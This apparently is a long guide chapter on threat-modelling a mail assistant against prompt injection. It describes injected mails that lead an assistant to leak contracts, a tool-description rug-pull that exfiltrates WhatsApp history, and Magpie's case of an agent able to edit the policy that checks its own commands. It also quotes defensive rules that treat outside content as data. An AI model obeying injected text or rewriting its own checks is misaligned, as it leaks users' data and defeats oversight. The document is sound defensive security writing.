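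### A hundred mails at one per cent

A stranger can send the mail assistant more than one message, so the chance p that a single attempt succeeds understates the risk.

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
2. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each mail has a success rate p of 1 per cent and a stranger sends n = 100 mails, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A filter that cuts p to 0.2 per cent reduces this chance to 18 per cent, but a stranger who sends 500 mails raises it to 63 per cent again. The filter lowers p and the gateway's daily cap on each sender limits n, so the two work well together.

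Measured rates show how far the formula can be trusted:

| Model and test | 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, February | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

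The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat. The formula's result is too high every time, because attempts are not independent when some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If one scenario in a hundred always broke and the other 99 never did, the average rate would be 1 per cent however often the attacker tried.

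The formula can also give too low a result, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. Attempts are also not independent when an attacker sends the same message to many inboxes. If a thousand employees use the same assistant, a message that works on one will probably work on most of the others. The expected number of successes is the same as if the results were independent, but the successes tend to come all at once.

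### Asking a person

Holding a tool call for an employee's approval helps only if the employee reads the request and would recognise a bad one. The published injection rates measure models, so the company can't use them to estimate how often its own staff would approve a bad request. Willison worries that people who get too many requests will approve everything, which is a reason to measure that rate.

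The team can first check the gateway's log for approvals made too quickly. People read about 240 words a minute, so an employee who releases a 300-word reply after five seconds can't have read it. The team can also include test requests that staff ought to refuse, after telling them that such tests take place. If employees release 6 out of 20, the estimated rate of wrongful approval is 30 per cent, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. Employees learn from these tests only if they are told the result each time.

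Someone who sees only "The assistant wants to use `reply`. Allow?" has nothing to judge. A reviewable request contains what the decision depends on:

```
Send this reply?
To:            anna.weber@example.com (outside the company)
Attachment:    Brandt contract.pdf
Why held:      only the sales team may read the attachment
Outside text:  one message from anna.weber@example.com
```

Below this, the employee should see the full reply exactly as it will be sent, with any invisible characters made visible. The gateway's code should write every line of the request. The request should not include the model's explanation, because a stranger's text in the context may have influenced it.

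Where the company puts the approval also matters. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool advertised as a source of random facts could later change its description and make an agent send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger. SmarterArticles argues that this made approval prompts irrelevant, because the agent used the real WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

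The demonstration shows that approving a tool once has limits. Developers should still review new tools and changed descriptions, because that review determines what the assistant may ever do. For a particular use, approval should come just before the final effect, when the employee can see who will receive what. In the earlier example of the ticket with a rival's contract terms, a request to approve "open a ticket" would look harmless, so the employee should instead be asked to approve "mail these terms to the customer".

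Approving only final effects also keeps the number of requests down. The assistant may run ten searches to answer one customer, but none of them sends anything out, so the employee reviews only the reply. If getting through the mail still takes dozens of approvals a day, the team should narrow the task or the data so that fewer replies need approval, because asking people to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long.

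### Entering these controls in the threat record

A filter, a trained model or an employee's approval should go into the threat record as something that lowers the frequency of a threat. "We have a prompt injection filter" doesn't tell a reader how much it helps. The entry needs a measured rate, the number of attempts behind it, a date and the versions tested. For the mail assistant's first threat, with invented figures, it could look like this:

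```
Threat:          a stranger gets the assistant to send out a contract
Stops it:        gateway compares the recipient with the readers of every text
Makes it rarer:  filter on incoming mail, version 3
Measured:        12 of 2,000 attacks made the assistant search for contracts (0.6%)
Test:            40 different messages, 50 attempts each, 1 December 2026
Model:           fixed version, with a log of which model answered
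Test again:      when the filter, the model or the instructions change
```

The company's own test is better evidence than a supplier's, because it uses the assistant's own tools and instructions. Until the company has run that test, the entry can use a supplier's rate if it includes the source and the kind of agent tested. An entry with a rate of zero should also include the number of attempts, since 0 out of 20 is much weaker evidence than 0 out of 2,000.

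For a severe threat, the "Stops it" line must not be empty. If the company's contracts are protected only by a filter that misses 0.6 per cent of attacks, a stranger would have about a 45 per cent chance of getting at least one attack through in 100 mails. The team should then change the design, for example by taking contracts out of any session that reads outside mail.

The assistant has no enforced control against mistaken summaries. If shipping a cancelled order would be expensive, the company can make the order system refuse to ship until an employee has opened the customer's latest message. The summary may still be wrong, but the employee can check it against the original before the order ships.

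## How is the threat record written and kept in step with the code?

The threat record is the written threat model, which contains the map of zones and crossings, the threats, the countermeasures and the remaining risks. It goes out of date when somebody changes the assistant without updating it, which happens easily when the record is a document on a shared drive. Teams therefore keep it in the repository, where developers store a program's files and their history. Git, which most repositories use, saves each set of changes as a commit with its own identifier. One commit can change both the code and the record, and after an incident anyone can look up what the record contained at the time.

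### What an entry contains

| Field | What to write | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number the team never uses again | Tests, tickets and commits can refer to the threat for years. |
| Crossing | Where the threat starts and where it does harm | A developer who changes a crossing can find the entries to reread. |
| Threat | One sentence with an actor, an action and a harm | A tester can try it. |
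| OWASP entry | Code, edition and name | Auditors and other teams can compare it with their own lists. |
| Countermeasure | What it does, and the file that does it | A reader can go and look at the code. |
| Test | The file or procedure, with the latest result | A reader can repeat it. |
| Owner | One person | Somebody has to answer questions about it. |
| Residual risk | What can still go wrong | The company knows what it is living with. |
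| Checked | A date and a commit | A reader can find out what has changed since. |

Here is the entry for the mail assistant's most urgent threat, with invented names, files and results:

```
T-01  A stranger gets a contract by e-mail

Status:          mitigated
Crossings:       1 (text comes in), 4 (request), 7 (mail goes out)
Threat:          A stranger sends the inbox a message that makes the assistant
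                 search for contracts and mail them to the stranger, so a
                 competitor learns what the company's customers pay.
OWASP:           LLM01:2026 Prompt injection
                 also LLM02:2026 Sensitive information disclosure
                 and LLM03:2026 Excessive agency
Countermeasure:  The gateway holds a reply unless the recipient may read every
                 text in the context.  gateway/reply.py
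                 A filter flags suspicious mail.  filters/incoming.py, version 3
Test:            tests/test_reply_readers.py, after every change
                 12 of 2,000 attacks made the assistant search for contracts,
                 1 December 2026
Owner:           Maria Lindt, gateway developer
Residual risk:   A contract has the wrong list of readers, or an employee
                 releases a held reply.
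Checked:         3 December 2026, against commit 4e1b7c2
```

The company has decided to live with the next one:

```
T-23  A stranger learns which tools the assistant has

Status:          accepted until 1 June 2027
Crossing:        7
Threat:          A stranger mails harmless-looking questions, and a reply names
                 the assistant's tools, so the stranger can write a more precise
                 attack.
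OWASP:           LLM08:2026 Hidden context exposure
Countermeasure:  None against the disclosure itself. The instructions and tool
                 descriptions contain no passwords.  prompts/
Test:            tests/test_no_secrets.py searches prompts/ for passwords and
                 keys, after every change
Why accepted:    A filter on replies would also hold harmless answers, and no
                 other countermeasure depends on keeping the names secret.
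Owner:           Jonas Pfeil, head of customer service
Residual risk:   A patient stranger will learn the names.
Look again:      Earlier, if a tool's name or description would give away
                 something confidential.
Checked:         3 December 2026, against commit 4e1b7c2
```

An accepted threat needs more explanation than a mitigated one, because the reader can't look at a countermeasure in the code. Its owner should be somebody with the authority to accept the loss. Developers save themselves work by accepting a threat instead of building a countermeasure, so it is better for the person whose customers would suffer to decide. An end date on the acceptance makes the company decide again, since the reasons may not hold for long.

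The commit under "Checked" is always an earlier one. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, so an entry can't contain the identifier of the commit that adds it. The field refers to the version of the code that somebody compared with the entry, and this command lists every later change to the file:

`git diff 4e1b7c2 HEAD -- gateway/reply.py`

If there is no output, `reply.py` is the same as when Maria Lindt last checked it. Squashing a change's commits into one when merging creates a new commit identifier, and the old one may no longer refer to a commit. Teams that do this can record Git's hash of the file's contents instead.

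The team should keep the threat record out of the folders that the assistant searches, because the residual risks listed in it are openings for an attacker, and a stranger could ask the assistant for the record.

### A Markdown file

Markdown is plain text with a few marks for headings and tables, so developers can read it without special software and reviewers can see exactly which lines a change adds or removes. At about 20 lines each, the 28 threats would fill a file of about 560 lines, so one file per crossing is easier to handle. Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011) argues that teams never keep large documents up to date and that small ones at least have a chance.

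Nothing checks a Markdown file by itself. The team has to write a script and run it in the build, the automatic procedure that assembles and tests the program after each change. A useful one is short:

```
for each tool in gateway/tools.yaml:
    fail unless some entry names the tool
for each entry:
    fail unless every field is filled in
    fail unless the OWASP code has an edition and a name
    fail unless the countermeasure's file and the test's file exist
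    warn if the countermeasure's file has changed since the entry's commit
    warn if the date for accepting the threat has passed
```

The last two lines only warn, because an acceptance can expire on a day when nobody has changed anything, and that shouldn't make the build block an urgent fix.

The script can check that a field is filled in but not whether the sentence in it is true, so a developer in a hurry can pass the check by writing "Residual risk: low".

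### Threagile

Threagile is an open-source tool that reads a model of a system from a file written in YAML, a text format made of names and values. The file describes the system's components, data, links between components and trust boundaries. Threagile treats this model as a graph and checks it against its standard rules and any that the team has added. It had about 40 standard rules when its developers presented it at an OWASP meeting in Frankfurt. After the check, Threagile produces diagrams, a report and lists of risks that other programs can read. People can also add threats by hand, for example after a workshop.

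This lets rules check the design itself. If a new link carries customer data to a weakly protected component, a rule can report the problem before anyone has thought about the link. According to DefectDojo, whose software for tracking security findings imports Threagile's results, the team keeps a status for each risk in the same file.

Threagile also checks for outdated risk acceptances. If a team accepts a risk on the link to an old ticket system and later removes the link, the acceptance no longer matches any risk in the model. Threagile treats this as an error unless the team sets an option that only logs it. In a Markdown file, the outdated acceptance could remain for years.

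In Threagile's example for GitHub, the build runs the tool on every change to `threagile.yaml` and saves the new diagram and report in the repository. But if a developer adds a tool to the assistant without editing `threagile.yaml`, no check runs. To catch this, the mail assistant's team would have to run Threagile on every change to the assistant and compare the components in the model with the tools in the gateway's list.

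### pytm

pytm, an OWASP project, uses a Python program as the model. According to OWASP's *pytm*, a chapter of its guide for developers, graphical tools such as Threat Dragon also save models as text, but people mainly enter them on the tool's screens. With pytm, people write the code, and the diagrams and reports come out of it. Version 1.4.1, from November 2026, has ready-made elements for language models and agents. Part of the mail assistant could look like this:

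```python
from pytm import TM, Actor, Boundary, Dataflow, LLM, Server

tm = TM("Mail assistant")
tm.description = "Reads the inbox, searches documents, answers customers"

outside = Boundary("Outside world")
gateway_zone = Boundary("Gateway zone")

sender = Actor("Sender of a message")
sender.inBoundary = outside

model = LLM("Hosted model with its context")
model.isThirdParty = True
model.processesUntrustedInput = True

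gateway = Server("Tool gateway")
gateway.inBoundary = gateway_zone
gateway.sourceFiles = ["gateway/reply.py"]

crossing_1 = Dataflow(sender, model, "1: outside text to the context")
crossing_4 = Dataflow(model, gateway, "4: model output to the gateway")

tm.process()
```

Each threat in pytm's database has a condition written as a line of Python, and pytm reports the threat when the condition is true. The condition for one kind of buffer overflow is true if an element uses environment variables and neither sanitises its input nor checks the input's length. A team can supply its own database, with conditions such as whether a data flow crosses a particular boundary. The database needs the same review as code because pytm runs the conditions as code. The project warns that somebody who can edit them can run a program on the build machine.

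The conditions test only what the developer has declared. If the model contains `sanitizesInput = True`, the buffer overflow disappears from the report even if the real server sanitises nothing. Threagile has the same limit because it reads a description that somebody wrote.

pytm can at least estimate whether that description is old. `sourceFiles` tells it which code an element stands for, and the option `--stale_days 14` checks whether the model and that code are more than 14 days apart. The number is a rough signal. It covers only the files that somebody listed, and correcting a typing error in the model makes the whole model look fresh. A team should also try the option on its build machine before relying on it. A fresh copy from Git gives every file about the same date on disk, so a comparison of those dates would find no lag.

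For a single assistant, Markdown with a short script is probably enough. The 28 threats came from asking about authorship and authority, and general rules about components would find few of them. The tools become more useful when a company wants the same rules applied to many systems, or when nobody updates the diagram by hand.

### One change from start to finish

Suppose an employee often asks the assistant about exchange rates and trade fairs, and a developer decides to give the assistant a web-search tool. The developer prepares a merge request, a proposed code change that other people review before it is added to the main version.

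1. The developer writes the function `search_web(query)` and adds it to `gateway/tools.yaml`. The build fails, because no entry in the threat record names the tool.
2. The developer asks the ten questions at the crossings that the tool uses. The query leaves the company at crossing 7, and the results bring strangers' text into the context at crossing 1. That gives two new threats, T-29 and T-30.
3. For T-29, the developer writes code that refuses a query if it contains wording from a confidential file, along with a test. The same merge request now changes the tool, the gateway, the tests and the record, and the build passes.
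4. The reviewer reads the record first and objects to T-29. A hidden instruction could make the model translate the contract before searching, and the wording would no longer match.
5. The developer replaces the rule. The gateway now refuses a search unless every text in the context is either public or the employee's own request. The assistant can look up an exchange rate when the employee asks, but it can't search the web while it is answering a customer's mail.
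6. The reviewer checks the new entry against the code and approves the merge request.

The new entry reads like this in the merge request, where a plus sign marks an added line (the remaining fields are left out here):

```
+ T-29  A web search takes private text out of the company
+ Status:          mitigated
+ Crossings:       4 (request), 7 (query goes out)
+ Threat:          A stranger's message makes the assistant put contract terms
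+                  into a search_web query, so outsiders can read them.
+ OWASP:           LLM01:2026 Prompt injection
+                  also LLM02:2026 Sensitive information disclosure
+ Countermeasure:  The gateway refuses the search unless every text in the
+                  context is public or the employee's own.  gateway/search.py
+ Residual risk:   The employee types something confidential into the request.
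```

The build caught the missing entry, but it took a reviewer to catch the weak rule, because the first version of T-29 was complete, its files existed and its test passed. Most Git hosting services let a team require a named person's approval when certain files change, and the gateway's list of tools is a good candidate for that requirement.

If the tool causes trouble, the team can revert the merge request. This removes the function, the rule and both entries in one step, so the record doesn't describe a tool that no longer exists. The numbers T-29 and T-30 are not reused.

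Some changes never pass through a merge request. For example, an administrator can switch on automatic copies in the ticket system, or the search company can start publishing popular queries. GitLab points out that a threat model needs revision when the environment changes, even if the feature stays the same. Scheduled reviews are a clumsy way to catch these changes, but checks in the repository can't detect them.

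### Where the reasons go

The current record shows which countermeasures the team uses, but not what else the team tried or why an awkward rule is worth keeping. arc42, a template for documenting software architecture, notes that developers often know about a decision because they can see it in the code, but don't know the reason for it.

Nygard describes what happens to a newcomer in that position. The newcomer can accept the old decision blindly, which is fine until circumstances change, or reverse it blindly and damage something without noticing. Nygard's remedy is the architecture decision record, a text file of one or two pages with a title, a status, the circumstances, the decision and its consequences, including the bad ones. The files have consecutive numbers and stay in the repository. The mail assistant's team might have written this one:

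```
Decision 4: A fresh context for each message

Status:        accepted, 12 October 2026
Context:       The gateway holds a reply if the recipient may not read every
               text in the context. With the whole morning's mail in one
               context, it held nearly every reply.
Decision:      We will give the model a fresh context for each message.
Consequences:  Routine replies go out without approval. The model reads its
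               instructions again for each message, which costs more. It can
               no longer notice that two customers report the same fault.
```

A year later, a new developer sees that the assistant reads the same instructions hundreds of times a day and wants to save money by handling the mail in batches. Decision 4 gives a reason against this that is missing from the code and entry T-01, and it also records that the team knew about the cost.

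The decision may still be wrong by then. If the team now labels each value, as CaMeL does, a second customer's message no longer holds up the first customer's reply, and batches become practical. The team then writes a new decision and marks Decision 4 as superseded. Cognitect advises keeping the old file because it is still useful to know what the team had decided.

The evidence for this practice is thin but encouraging. When Nygard wrote, a few of the company's projects had used the format for about three months, and all of the six to ten developers who had worked on them said they valued the background it gave. Martin Fowler's *Architecture Decision Record* suggests keeping each record to about a page, with links to longer material. Nygard pointed out that managers, who don't work in a repository, can read the records as formatted pages through a link to the hosting service. The same link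 works for the head of customer service who has to renew T-23.

Smaller reasons fit in the commit message, the note that a developer attaches to each commit. For the search tool it could be:

```
Refuse web searches when private text is in the context

The first version searched the query for wording from confidential files, so a translated contract would have passed. The gateway now checks who may read each text in the context.

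Threats: T-29, T-30
```

`git blame` shows the commit that last changed each line of a file, so a developer puzzled by the rule can trace it to this message. The discussion between developer and reviewer is easier to lose, because merge request comments are stored in the hosting service's database and not in the repository. Squashing may also replace several careful messages with one title. The developer should therefore put the reason in the message that survives the merge.

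### Why the edition belongs in the code

The code LLM08 has had three meanings on the OWASP list: excessive agency (OWASP, 2023), vector and embedding weaknesses in the 2025 edition, and hidden context exposure since August 2026. pytm's own threat list also uses LLM codes, and there LLM08 means disclosure of sensitive information through output. An auditor who finds "LLM08: accepted" in an old record, with no list or edition named, can't tell whether the company accepted the risk of disclosure or of excessive agency.

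The content behind a link can change too. In July 2026, an OWASP page with "excessive agency" still in its address contained the text of *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The record should give each entry's name beside its number because people also get the numbers wrong. Cyber Security News listed misinformation as LLM08 in its article on the 2026 edition, where it is LLM07.

The codes correspond like this:

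| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| LLM02 Insecure output handling | LLM05 Improper output handling | LLM10 |
| LLM03 Training data poisoning | LLM04 Data and model poisoning | LLM05 |
| LLM04 Model denial of service | LLM10 Unbounded consumption | LLM06 |
| LLM05 Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM04 |
| LLM06 Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 |
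| LLM07 Insecure plugin design | Divided among other entries | Divided among other entries |
| LLM08 Excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 |
| LLM10 Model theft | LLM10 Unbounded consumption | LLM06 |
| None | LLM07 System prompt leakage | LLM08 Hidden context exposure |
| None | LLM08 Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM09 |

Updating a threat record by search and replace will corrupt it if the codes don't include their edition. From 2025 to 2026, LLM07 became LLM08, LLM08 became LLM09 and LLM09 became LLM07. Replacing them in that order merges the LLM07 entries with the LLM08 entries, then merges both with the LLM09 entries, and finally labels them all LLM07. Entries about leaked instructions, document search and wrong answers all end up as misinformation, and nothing in the file shows which was which. The other five changed codes also form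 a loop (3, 4, 5, 10, 6 and back to 3). If the codes include editions, the first replacement produces LLM08:2026, and the second changes only LLM08:2025, so the entries stay separate.

A migration then takes six steps:

1. Write the conversion table into the repository, and have a second person check it against both editions.
2. Replace each code, edition and name together, and note the old one, as in "LLM08:2026 Hidden context exposure (was LLM07:2025)".
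3. Decide by hand where OWASP divided an entry, as it did with insecure plugin design.
4. Ask the question again where OWASP widened an entry, as it did with hidden context exposure. A team that migrates may find T-23, which is about tool names, only now.
5. Leave the team's own identifiers and priorities alone. A new rank on the list doesn't make the mail assistant any more or less dangerous.
6. Commit the migration separately from any other change, and have the build reject older editions in current entries.

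Old commit messages, superseded decisions and finished audit reports keep their old codes, which were correct for their edition of the OWASP list and can still be looked up in it.

### What European law requires

European law will soon require some companies to keep such a record. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware that connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers must document an assessment of cybersecurity risks and update it as appropriate during the product's support period (Springlex, 2024). They must keep the technical documentation, which includes this assessment, for at least 10 years, according to *Draw up and maintain technical documentation containing all Annex VII elements*. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, and the support period must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter, according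 to Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The Act does not cover software that a company's own IT staff write for internal use, so it would apply to the mail assistant only if the company put it on the market. The AI Act requires risk management and up-to-date technical documentation for high-risk systems, but a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An assistant that sorts customers' mail is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applications probably would.

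### How GitLab does it

GitLab keeps its threat models in a repository of their own, and an AI agent writes most of the first drafts. The handbook describes a route with two human reviews:

1. An employee opens the Threat Model Agent and describes the feature. The agent asks questions and drafts a data-flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data. The employee confirms each threat before it goes in.
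2. After the employee agrees, the agent opens a merge request marked as a draft. The draft also serves as storage, because a chat with the agent can end without warning.
3. The feature team compares the draft with how the feature really works, removes false alarms and adds threats that the agent missed.
4. The author takes off the draft mark, and the application security team reviews the result.
5. Each threat gets an issue, GitLab's term for a ticket, with a person and a due date. The team discusses there how to avoid, prevent, detect or recover from the threat, and a security engineer reviews the solution before it goes into the code.

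The agent can also improve an existing threat model or score it against a 22-point checklist. The score helps make the documents uniform, but a threat model can contain every required part and still miss the worst threat. The handbook tells employees to use at least Claude Opus 5, because smaller models find noticeably fewer threats, and it calls the agent's output "never final". It gives no figures for how many threats the agent misses.

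Every threat has an owner, as in the fields above. The first owner is usually the project manager, who sets the priority and passes the issue on. GitLab also allows an issue to be public if it proposes an improvement, but not if it describes a weakness in the running product.

A central repository suits a security team that looks after hundreds of features, because every threat model is in one place and has the same structure. However, a developer who changes a feature can't update its threat model in the same merge request. Under the handbook, the developer's team is responsible for requesting an update, and the security engineer helps notice when one is due. A company that copies this arrangement could make the product's build fail if a merge request changes a gateway's rules without linking to a matching change in the central repository.

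## What does such a record look like in a real project?

Apache Magpie's maintainers publish its threat model alongside the code and last revised it in November 2026. Magpie consists of skills, which are written instructions for a coding agent such as Claude Code, and the programs those skills call. Open-source maintainers run it on their own computers to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and prepare releases. The project's introduction says that the agent proposes and the human decides.

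Its security skills do a job much like the mail assistant's. They read mail that strangers send to a project's private security list, copy each report into a private tracker, draft replies, and help prepare the fix and the public advisory. A reported flaw has to stay secret until the advisory comes out.

The main part of the document covers the whole framework in 19 numbered sections. Appendix B contains an older STRIDE model of the security skills, with 33 threats, 36 countermeasures and 11 residual risks, so anyone who reads only the main part will miss most of the threats.

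### Roles, boundaries and attackers

The table of roles gives each party a level of trust and a reason. The maintainer who runs the agent is trusted because that person owns the computer and approves every change. Settings that reviewers have merged are trusted too. A third-party skill is trusted only in the exact version the project has pinned, and a model provider only for the kinds of data the project has approved. People who send mail, comment or propose changes are untrusted. The model is classed as a "semi-trusted executor".

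The maintainers drew five boundaries in May for the security skills (B1 to B5) and added four in October for the whole framework.

| Boundary | What it separates | Main danger | Nearest crossing on the mail assistant's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Outside text and the skill | The model treats content as an instruction | 1 and 3 |
| B2 | The skill and the private tracker | The agent reads or changes reports without permission | 3 and 5 |
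| B3 | The private tracker and the public repository | Confidential text becomes public | 7 |
| B4 | The time before and after the advisory | Somebody learns of the flaw too early | 7 |
| B5 | The agent's computer and outside services | Data leaves through an allowed host, or a tampered page comes back | 1 and 7 |
| B6 | The agent and the enforcement layer, which is code outside the sandbox that checks its commands | The agent's commands or files mislead that code | 4 |
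| B7 | Suppliers of code and the maintainer's computer | A hostile update | 8 |
| B8 | Settings and the agent | A setting weakens a safety rule | None |
| B9 | Magpie and other companies' models | Private text goes out, or bad advice comes back | 1 and 8 |

At B6, the maintainers treat both the commands the agent requests and every file it can write as untrusted input. Code outside Magpie's sandbox once read a policy file that the agent could edit, so the agent could have changed the rules for its own requests. The mail assistant's gateway would have the same flaw if it loaded `tools.yaml` from a folder the assistant can write to.

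B8 is weaker than it looks. Project settings may add to the safety rules but not relax them. The model applies that restriction as it reads the settings, and no code checks it.

The record names eight adversaries:

- P1, a malicious reporter, can write anything in a message but can't read the tracker.
- P2, a hostile contributor, reads everything public and looks for hints of a secret flaw.
- P3, a compromised package, runs code on the maintainer's computer.
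- P4, a network attacker, tries to alter pages and records on their way to the agent.
- P5, a negligent insider, means no harm but pastes text in the wrong place or loosens a setting.
- P6, a steered agent, is the model after it has read hostile text.
- P7, a hostile repository, has files in the places where Magpie looks for its settings.
- P8, a compromised source of code, is an unreviewed change to Magpie or a skill supplier under an attacker's control.

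The model is therefore both a semi-trusted role and an attacker (P6). Whoever writes enforcement code has to assume that P6 can produce any command and write any file the sandbox allows. The maintainers kept P8 on the list because Magpie's main branch currently accepts changes without a second person's approval.

### One hostile report from start to finish

Row A.1 in Appendix B covers a reporter who hides an instruction in a message to make the agent misclassify the report. For example, the message might claim that the security team has already judged a flaw harmless. The row lists the threat as tampering at boundary B1, with P1 as the adversary, and gives three countermeasures.

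The redactor (M.1) is a program that replaces personal data with identifiers before the model reads a report. It protects privacy but seems unlikely to help here, because an instruction that contains no personal data would pass through unchanged. The maintainers also admit that not every skill calls the redactor yet.

M.2 separates instructions from data. The import skill puts the message in a block that GitHub displays as plain text, so tracking images in it don't load. If the skill detects an injection, it adds a warning above the message, and the warning stays in the tracker for later readers. Five skills also repeat the rule that outside content is never an instruction, because the agent could lose the original rule when its software shortens a long conversation. GitHub enforces the plain-text display, but the block, the warning and the rule are only labels in the model's context.

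M.6 makes the triage mode read-only on the public repository. The countermeasure table cites a documentation page for this, not code. The record leaves enforcement to each project, which can give the agent an access token without write permission for that repository.

The maintainer also has to confirm any change to the tracker before it is made, so the main residual risk is that the model is fooled and the maintainer agrees with it. The record assumes a competent reviewer. According to the record, a reviewer who approves everything turns Magpie into an autonomous system, which the threat model doesn't cover.

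The hostile sentence can also take effect later. A week after the import, another skill reads the tracker entry to update the report's status, and the sentence enters a fresh context. According to M.11, this skill determines the status from outside events, such as whether the project has merged or released a fix, and ignores comments. But M.11 is itself an instruction in a skill file. At least ten of the 36 countermeasures cite only skill files, so a model steered by hostile text could ignore them. The maintainers acknowledge in residual risk 9 that no runtime mechanism stops one skill from behaving like another.

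### The Alpha-Omega rubric

The main part of the record follows a rubric, or outline with rules, from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds security work on open-source software. Alpha-Omega has been dealing with a large number of vulnerability reports written by language models. Maintainers have to check each report by hand, and the rubric is meant to make that faster. Its 19 sections start with the software's scope, boundaries, settings, inputs, outputs and dependencies. The next sections cover the adversaries, what the project does and doesn't promise, and what its users must do themselves. The last ones cover misuse, known false alarms, reasons to revise the threat model, possible verdicts on a report and open questions.

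A person or a program takes a report through the following checks and stops at the first one that fits:

1. The report matches a known false alarm.
2. The component is unsupported.
3. The settings are unsupported.
4. The failure belongs to a dependency that Magpie used as documented.
5. The attacker would need control of a trusted input.
6. The attacker would need an ability that the model excludes.
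7. The project has disclaimed the property.
8. The report shows a broken promise, so it is valid.
9. Nothing fits, so the threat model has a gap and somebody has to look.

The record applies this to an invented report that the GitLab adapter follows a redirect to another host and sends it the access token. The component is supported, the network attacker is P4, and no disclaimer applies. The behavior breaks a promise about credentials, so the report is valid and critical.

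Some exclusions are common to many projects. *not a security issue* (2026) examines what projects exclude in about 500 repositories that have some kind of threat model file. The most widely copied exclusion comes from Google's Chrome browser, which rules out attacks by someone who can already run programs as the user. Magpie excludes the same attacker at step 6.

Other Apache projects have adopted the approach. Apache APISIX's *Threat Model* (2026) follows a similar rubric, and Apache Groovy's *threat model* includes a machine-readable version, which Magpie hasn't produced yet. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), 75 project committees with more than 180 repositories prepared threat models before the foundation scanned 230 repositories with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in August. Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth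 less, which the foundation attributes to the scanner spending less effort rediscovering design decisions that the projects had already documented. The cheaper scans may have found fewer real flaws, though, since a scan would also cost less if it skipped an area that a threat model had wrongly excluded.

### What Magpie promises, and what only looks like protection

Each of the 36 claimed properties has conditions, a symptom that would show it is broken, a severity and a source. For example, Magpie promises that every action that changes something will wait for the maintainer's confirmation. The condition is that the agent software's confirmation prompts are switched on, the symptom is a change made without a prompt, and the severity is high. With these details, a tester can check the promise and a user can see which setting cancels it.

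The promises also cover what happens when a check breaks. Vetted-ops, which runs only commands from a fixed catalogue, refuses the request, while Agent-guard, which inspects commands before they run, lets the command through. A team should know which its own gateway does, because an attacker who can crash a check that fails open can get past it.

Magpie also lists 17 properties it does not provide. Many have a "false friend", a feature that a reader might mistake for that protection.

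| False friend | What somebody might assume | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| A skill's rule that it never does something | The agent can't do it | The model can break the rule. |
| A list of forbidden shell commands | The agent can't run them | The list is advisory, and the network allowlist is the real control. |
| Agent-guard | It contains the agent | It doesn't stop a command that reads the user's secret keys. |
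| Egress-gateway, which allows only listed hosts | Data can't leave | Data can leave through a listed host such as github.com. |
| Identifiers in place of names | Nobody can trace them to a person | Anybody with a likely name can compute its identifier and compare. |
| An empty result from a private mail archive | There is no such mail | The agent may not have had access. |

The mail assistant's record could benefit from a list like this. For example, its panel's allowlist of image hosts looks safer than it is, as EchoLeak showed.

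Every claim also has one of four tags. "Documented" means a maintainer wrote it in a repository file, which the tag cites. "Maintainer", with a date, means a member of the project's committee confirmed it. "Assumption" marks a cautious default that nobody has approved. "Inferred" marks something the drafter worked out from the code or from a missing feature. An inferred claim can never justify closing a report, and under the strict policy Magpie chose, neither can an assumption. These rules help when an agent writes the draft, since its guesses can read just like the project's policy.

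The November version has no inferred or assumed claims left. Of its 36 claims, 27 are documented and 9 are confirmed by a maintainer. All 17 disclaimers are documented. But "documented" doesn't mean that code enforces the claim. For example, one of Magpie's documented promises is that installation of a pinned version will stop if the version's tag has moved to different code. For the framework itself, the agent makes this check by following the setup skill, and no code enforces it.

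### Testing the record on past flaws

The sorting procedure checks disclaimers before promises, so a disclaimer that is too broad can close a report of a real flaw. The maintainers tested for this before they published the draft. Magpie has no published advisories, so they took about 40 issues, code changes and scanner alerts from the project's history and sorted them blind. An item the project had fixed should never have ended up closed, but three did:

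| Flaw the project had fixed | Why the draft closed it | How the maintainers narrowed the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A test runner followed file links out of the sandbox. | Tools for developing Magpie counted as unsupported. | They are now supported. |
| Rules against writing to certain files had no effect. | The disclaimer about forbidden shell commands also covered rules for the agent's file tools. | It covers only shell commands. |
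| The agent could edit the policy file of vetted-ops. | A disclaimer about vetted-ops also covered the policy file. | It excludes the policy file. |

Reviewers then found two more clauses that were too broad. One disclaimed the container gateway's filter that keeps projects apart, although Magpie documents that filter as a protection. The other could have been used to close a report about hostile code in a dependency escaping Magpie's own containment. The backtest also found already fixed flaws that no promise covered, so the maintainers added five, raising the total from 31 to 36.

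The three failures are the most useful result because they show that a careful first draft wrongly dismissed about one past item in thirteen. After the changes, no fixed item ended up closed, but that is weaker evidence because the maintainers had adjusted the text to fit those same items. Flaws reported after November will be a better test.

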